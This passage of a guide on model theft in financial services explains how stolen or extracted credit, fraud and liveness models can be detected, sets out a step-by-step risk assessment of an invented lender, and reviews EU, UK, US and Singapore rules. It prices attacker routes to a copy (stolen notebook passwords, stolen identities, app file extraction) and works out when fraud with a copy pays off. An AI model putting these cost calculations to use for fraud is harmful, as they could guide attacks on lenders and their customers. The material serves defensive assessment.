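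Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks designed to pass from a language model's answers into a copy trained on them. The test for one of them, Radioactivity, calculates the probability of seeing such strong evidence of the watermark by chance. That probability was about one in 40 million for a copy trained on marked answers, but it was almost exactly the same for a copy made in the same way from unmarked answers. An owner who relied on it would have wrongly concluded, with near certainty, that the second copy contained the watermark.

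To fingerprint a model, the owner looks for behaviour that the original and a copy already share, so the model's answers don't have to change. Liu and colleagues tested a fingerprint called DuFFin on three copies and four models that weren't copies. Among the 12 possible pairs of a copy and a non-copy, DuFFin scored the copy higher in only two. Three of the four non-copies came from the original's developer, which made the comparison harder, but two of the copies scored lower than even the fourth, which came from a different company.

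Researchers test watermark removal by rewriting the answers before training the copy. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, write that substituting words, paraphrasing, and translating text into another language and back can weaken a watermark. Liu and colleagues translated watermarked answers into French and back, then trained a copy on them. The probability reported by Radioactivity rose from 31% to 80%, but 31% was already too high to prove copying. The translation also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%, so removing a watermark this way can hurt the copier more than it helps.

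A third method, dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in 2021, checks a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. Like membership inference, it relies on a model responding differently to records it was trained on and records it wasn't. A copy may inherit some of these differences. The owner compares the suspect's behaviour on a group of the owner's training records with its behaviour on similar unused records, then tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

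Dataset inference would probably not help the owner of a small credit model, which retains too little about individual loans. It could also lead to false accusations, since a rival's model trained on some of the same loan records, lawfully bought, could show the same gap.

A dishonest owner could also fabricate evidence, for example by choosing the marked inputs after seeing how the suspect model answers. Depositing the inputs and the test with an independent party before releasing the model would help prevent this. All three methods require access to the suspect model, so they may help a lender sue a rival but won't reveal a copy that a fraudster keeps on a laptop.

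### Making a copy less useful

Limits on queries don't help once someone has stolen the parameter file, but the owner can still make the copy less useful by changing the deployed model or the systems around it.

Regular retraining makes a copy out of date, but a fraudster can often still use an outdated copy, such as one of last year's version of the lender's model. To make the copy much less useful, the new version has to weigh the inputs differently or use new ones. The lender then has to test the new version and explain its decisions, which limits how often it can change the model.

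Combining two models helps if the thief has only one of them. Suppose the lender adds a second model, z = x1 − 3·x2 + 0.9, and approves an applicant only if both models give a p below 0.20. A fraudster with a copy of the first model understates the debt input as 0.1 and declares an income of 35,000. The first model gives a p below 0.20, but the second gives 0.25, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender would also refuse an honest applicant with a debt input of 0.1 and an income of 37,000, who would have been approved under the first model alone.

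The lender should store the two models separately, because otherwise one breach could expose both. Combining models gives less protection against extraction, because an attacker who queries the lender sees the combined decision and can copy it.

Adversarial training can help protect a model even against an attacker who has an exact copy of it. Since its results on credit networks were mixed, a lender should test its retrained model by attacking it before using it.

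Checking facts can protect the lender even if the fraudster has a perfect copy of the model. If the lender verifies income with the employer, the applicant with a debt input of 0.5 and an income of 15,000 can lie only about debt. At that income, the model approves only if the debt input is below −0.49, which is impossible, so no false debt figure will get the loan.

Verification slows honest applicants and is harder for people with irregular incomes. A fraudster may forge payslips or, as with SCHUFA's public score, choose a stolen identity that scores well, so the lender also has to check that the applicant is the person named on the form.

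## Assessing a financial deployment step by step

The invented lender now has three models: a loan model it built itself, a card-fraud score it rents from a supplier, and a liveness check in its mobile app. A thief would look for the loan model on the lender's own systems, the fraud score at another of the supplier's clients, and the liveness check on any phone with the app. An assessment that covered only the lender's own servers would miss the fraud score and the liveness check.

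The table shows eight assessment steps for each model. Its figures are invented, as are all later figures about this lender, its supplier and its attackers.

| Step | Loan model | Card-fraud score | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List who receives outputs or files | Applicants and three brokers: decisions and reasons. Loan officers: scores. Forty staff: loan records. Six staff and the hosting company: model files | The lender's payment system and 59 other clients: scores. The supplier: model files | Anyone who installs the app: model files |
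| 2. Find the access people have without breaking in | Decision, plus reasons in words | Cardholders: decision. Other clients: full score | Architecture, parameters and preprocessing |
| 3. Find the cheapest route to a copy | Stolen password to a notebook: $800 | Another client's stolen login, used to score 20,000 made-up payments: $2,000 | Taking the files from the app: $3,000 of skilled work |
| 4. Estimate when the copy pays for itself | 9th loan application | 334th attempted payment | 11th attempt to open an account |
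| 5. Estimate the loss before the lender notices | $240,000 in three months | $30,000 in two days | $90,000 in 30 days |
| 6. Choose the main controls | Verify income; require a second login factor | Add a check of the lender's own | Add a different check on the server |
| 7. Test: successes per 100 attacks with the new controls | 10 with a copy, 5 with queries only | 20 with a copy, 17 with queries only | 20 with a copy, 5 with queries only |
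| 8. Record the loss that remains | $24,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 |

### Who could get a copy, and how

The assessor should build the list in step 1 from access records, contracts and the data that the software sends, rather than from an organisation chart, which leaves out backups, log files and people who kept their old access when they changed jobs. For the loan model, the list includes 40 employees who have never opened the model, because they can read the loan records and those records are enough to rebuild it.

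In step 2, the assessor assigns each recipient an access level from the table in the first section. For the liveness check, any member of the public has the highest level. For the fraud score, cardholders see only whether a payment goes through, but the supplier's other clients see full scores and can send made-up payments as tests.

Step 3 is to price every route, including accounts, stolen identities and skilled work. Copying the loan model from decisions alone takes about 21 applications. The lender flags anyone who reapplies with a different income, so each application needs a new stolen identity, which costs $100, and the copy costs about $2,100. The reasons in the refusal letters might save a few applications. A stolen password for a data scientist's notebook costs only $800, and the notebook contains a second password that opens the model registry.

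In a real assessment, such prices are guesses, and only their order matters much. If the prices of two routes are within a factor of two, the assessor should treat both routes as the cheapest.

### Whether a copy would pay

The earlier formula for when a copy saves queries, N > Q/(s·q − t), also works in money once each attempt has a price. An exact copy reduces the applications a fraudster needs for each loan from two on average to one, which saves $100 per loan. A thief who paid $800 for the copy comes out ahead from the ninth loan, and one who paid $2,100 to extract the model comes out ahead from the 22nd.

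A copy of the fraud score is a worse purchase. Without a copy, the fraudster uses up four stolen cards, at $10 each, for every payment that gets through. The copy doesn't include the cards' payment histories, so only 40% of the payments designed with it work. Each attempt with the copy therefore uses one card and gets 0.4 payments through on average, which would take 0.4·4 = 1.6 cards without it. That saves 0.6 cards, or $6, per attempt, so the fraudster needs 334 attempts to recover the copy's $2,000 cost.

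For the liveness check, a fraudster without a copy of the model uses up five stolen identities per account. With a copy, 80% of the forged faces pass, and the rest fail because the fraudster's test setup differs from a real phone camera. The copy therefore saves an average of 0.8·5 − 1 = 3 identities, or $300, per attempt.

These calculations assume that a fraudster learns nothing from one attempt that helps with the next. In practice fraudsters often do, so the calculations somewhat overstate how useful a copy is.

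For step 5, the assessor multiplies the number of attempts made before anyone notices by the share that succeed and the loss from each success. The lender discovers bad loans when the first payments fail to arrive, about three months after approval. By then the fraudster has made 30 applications, all successful, with a loss of $8,000 on each. Cardholders report fraud within about two days, by which time the fraudster has made 500 attempts, and 40% of them succeed with a loss of $150 each. Against the liveness check, the fraudster makes 75 attempts in 30 days, and 80% of them succeed with a loss of $1,500 each.

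Comparing steps 4 and 5 shows whether a copy is worth stealing. The loan fraudster makes 30 applications before the lender notices and needs only nine to break even. The account fraudster makes 75 attempts and needs 11. The card fraudster makes 500 attempts and needs 334, so a copy of the fraud score earns back its cost against this lender alone, but with only $1,000 left over.

Detecting fraud sooner is therefore also a control. If the lender phoned new borrowers after one month and discovered the fraud then, the fraudster would have ten loans instead of 30. The loss would fall to $80,000, and the fraudster would barely recover the cost of the copy.

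### Choosing and testing controls

Requiring a second login factor blocks the $800 route to the loan model but not the $2,100 route, which is still profitable within three months. The lender therefore also verifies income, which works regardless of how the fraudster got the copy. If verification catches nine in ten false incomes, three of the 30 loans get through, and the lender loses $24,000.

The lender can't change the supplier's fraud model, but it can add its own check, such as a limit on the first payment to an unfamiliar shop. Suppose this halves the success rate of payments designed using the copy, to 20%, and raises the number of cards a fraudster without a copy uses per success from four to six. The copy then saves only $2 per attempt, so the fraudster needs 1,000 attempts to recover its cost, twice as many as they can make before anyone notices.

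Encrypting the liveness model would raise the $3,000 price, but the model would still be on the phone. A server check that catches three quarters of the remaining forged faces reduces the loss to $22,500. The server check has to use a different model from the one in the app, or the fraudster could prepare for both checks with the same copy.

Step 7 has two exercises. In the copy-based exercise, a test team gets the model files, the preprocessing code and the threshold, and designs 100 attacks offline. In the query-only exercise, a second team gets only what an ordinary applicant or cardholder sees. Both teams submit their attacks to a test version of the whole system, including its fixed rules and human reviewers. The lender doesn't have the files for the supplier's fraud model, so the copy-based team trains a surrogate on past fraud scores, with the supplier's permission. If the reviewers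 don't know when the exercises will happen, the lender can also measure how long they take to notice the attacks.

The gap between the two results estimates what a copy adds. For the liveness check, the gap of 20 successes against 5 is too large to put down to chance, so protecting the model matters even with the server check. The gaps for the fraud score (20 against 17) and the loan model (10 against 5) could easily be chance. Even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 3%.

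The record in step 8 should name the person who accepted the remaining loss and the assumption that matters most. For the loan model, that assumption is that verification catches nine in ten false incomes. If it catches only eight, the remaining loss doubles to $48,000. These are losses from a single campaign, not yearly averages, and nobody has good data on how often such campaigns happen. The lender should repeat the assessment when it adds a broker, the supplier changes its model, or a new version of the app comes out.

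### When many institutions rent the same model

Without the lender's extra check, an attacker needs 334 attempted payments to recover the cost of copying the fraud score, but can spread them across the 60 institutions the supplier serves, with about six at each. If 40% succeed, each institution loses about $360, which may be too little to start an investigation, and only the supplier could see the pattern. Likewise, a forged face that passed in one of the 81 apps with SenseTime's liveness model might have passed in many of the others.

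Outside suppliers already provide much of the AI in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and found that 75% were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years. A third of all uses came from third parties, up from 17% two years earlier, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Finextra also notes that nearly half of the firms using AI only partly understood it.

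Supply is also concentrated. CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary of the survey, reports that the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These 2024 figures may be out of date. The Bank planned a new survey for 2026, according to its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on the 2024 results while that work was under way.

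The 44% doesn't show how many firms share a fraud or credit model, because two banks that name the same supplier may use it for different tasks, or the supplier may train a separate model for each. A lender has to ask whether other clients use the same parameters. If they don't, a copy made through another client is only a surrogate for the lender's model, and fewer attacks will transfer.

The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates national financial authorities, identifies three vulnerabilities in relying on a few suppliers: criticality (how much a firm depends on a supplier), concentration (how few suppliers there are) and substitutability (how easily the firm could replace one). Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up* quotes the Board's warning about operational vulnerabilities, such as those a firm might face if its supplier went offline.

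The same three properties also affect the harm from theft. If someone stole the fraud model, a lender that could switch suppliers within a week would lose much less than one that needed a year. The contract should therefore set a short deadline for the supplier to tell its clients about a theft. The lender should also ask whether each client has its own login, whether clients can score made-up payments, and how soon the supplier could replace the model.

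Authorities don't have a clear view of this risk either. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the Board found in the same report that third-party dependencies were particularly hard to monitor, partly because of limited data. In June 2026, the Board opened a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), but its decisions aren't binding.

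Sharing a model also has benefits. The supplier can learn from fraud against all 60 institutions, and one update can protect every client. A small lender's own fraud model would probably be worse, so the shared risk is usually a reason to add an independent check rather than to stop renting.

### What supervisors ask for

Few official texts on AI in finance mention model theft, and most of those that do only give advice. The US Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector*, published in March 2024, lists model extraction as a threat to AI systems, alongside data poisoning, data leakage and evasion. It describes risks and suggests next steps but creates no duties.

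The *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024), which Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote for organisations in any industry, warn that attackers may probe a model "to steal the model".

The EU AI Act also mentions model theft, but only in recital 115, which is about general-purpose models powerful enough to pose systemic risks. Article 15, which will apply to credit scoring, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, evasion and "confidentiality attacks". Stealing a model is a confidentiality attack in the ordinary sense of the words, so Article 15 implies a duty to prevent it.

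Of the invented lender's three models, only the loan model would have to meet Article 15, and the lender, as its developer, would be responsible for compliance. The Act treats judging a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. It also excludes biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, an exclusion that probably covers the liveness check.

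The duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A model already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, payment firms and most other regulated financial firms. It requires them to identify and classify their information assets, which it defines as any collection of information worth protecting. A parameter file fits that definition, although DORA doesn't mention model theft.

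Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't cover the rented fraud score, so DORA may do more to protect it. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and, for critical or important functions, to secure the right to inspect and audit the supplier. Some firms must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years, and could include their model registry in the next test.

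American guidance on models doesn't address theft at all. On 17 April 2026, three banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, but not how they keep them from being stolen. It is also lighter than many banks might expect:

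- it is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets
- it creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it
- it excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to ask for information, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026)

A bank can still use the guidance for this purpose. It describes an inventory of models, and a bank could add a column listing everyone who holds a copy of each one. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts, and an exercise that uses a copy to attack the model would be a good example. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from models that rely on common data or methods, and validate vendor models even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

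Financial firms' security duties in the United States come mostly from rules that protect customer information, such as those under the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act. These rules cover the loan records used to train a model but probably not the model itself, which is a file of 31 parameters that identifies nobody. A lender could therefore comply and still leave its model exposed.

In February 2026, the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which includes 230 control objectives. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. The law firm lists data, validation and third-party risk among the areas the framework covers, but has no separate entry for model security. The framework adapts a general one from NIST, as Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources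 for Financial Institutions* explains, and NIST's version does mention the theft of models through their query interfaces.

The framework isn't binding, but ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). A lender could therefore use it to get security commitments from a supplier that would otherwise refuse them.

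The newest rules are the guidelines on AI risk that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every type of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists cybersecurity among the controls that MAS expects, but doesn't mention model theft. Under the guidelines, institutions remain accountable for third-party AI and should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a service if they can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

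The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that MAS expects stricter controls on AI that makes credit decisions, as well as an inventory of all AI in use. Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to set up the inventory, oversight and risk assessments, and another year for controls such as testing and monitoring. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a summary of the 2025 draft, also mentions security reviews before deployment and controls for retiring old models, both of which would help against theft.

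### Common errors

The lender's loan model runs only on internal systems, which firms often treat as enough to make a model safe, but 40 employees can read the records behind it. If each employee has a 1% chance of having a password stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 33%. Limiting access to the six people who maintain the model would lower that chance to 6%.

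Testing with only query access can make a system look much safer than it is. In the invented exercises, the liveness check and the server check together stopped 95 of 100 attacks by the team that had only queries, and 80 of 100 by the team that had a copy of the model. Anyone with the app can get a copy of this model, so the second result is the one to plan for.

Secrecy is useful as an extra obstacle but shouldn't be the main control. Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. A firm can replace a stolen key in minutes, but may need months to retrain, validate and approve a credit model. To test its controls, a firm can imagine that someone has published the loan formula and check which ones would still work. Income verification would, but rounding the scores would no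 longer protect anything.

Finally, a firm can spend its money defending the wrong route. Suppose the lender buys a query monitor that raises the cost of extracting the loan model from $2,100 to $10,000. A thief can still buy the notebook password for $800, so the cheapest copy costs $800, as before. If the lender instead requires a second login factor, which raises the cost of the password route to $6,000, the cheapest copy costs $2,100. The query monitor helps only once the second factor is in place, when it raises the cost of the cheapest copy to $6,000.
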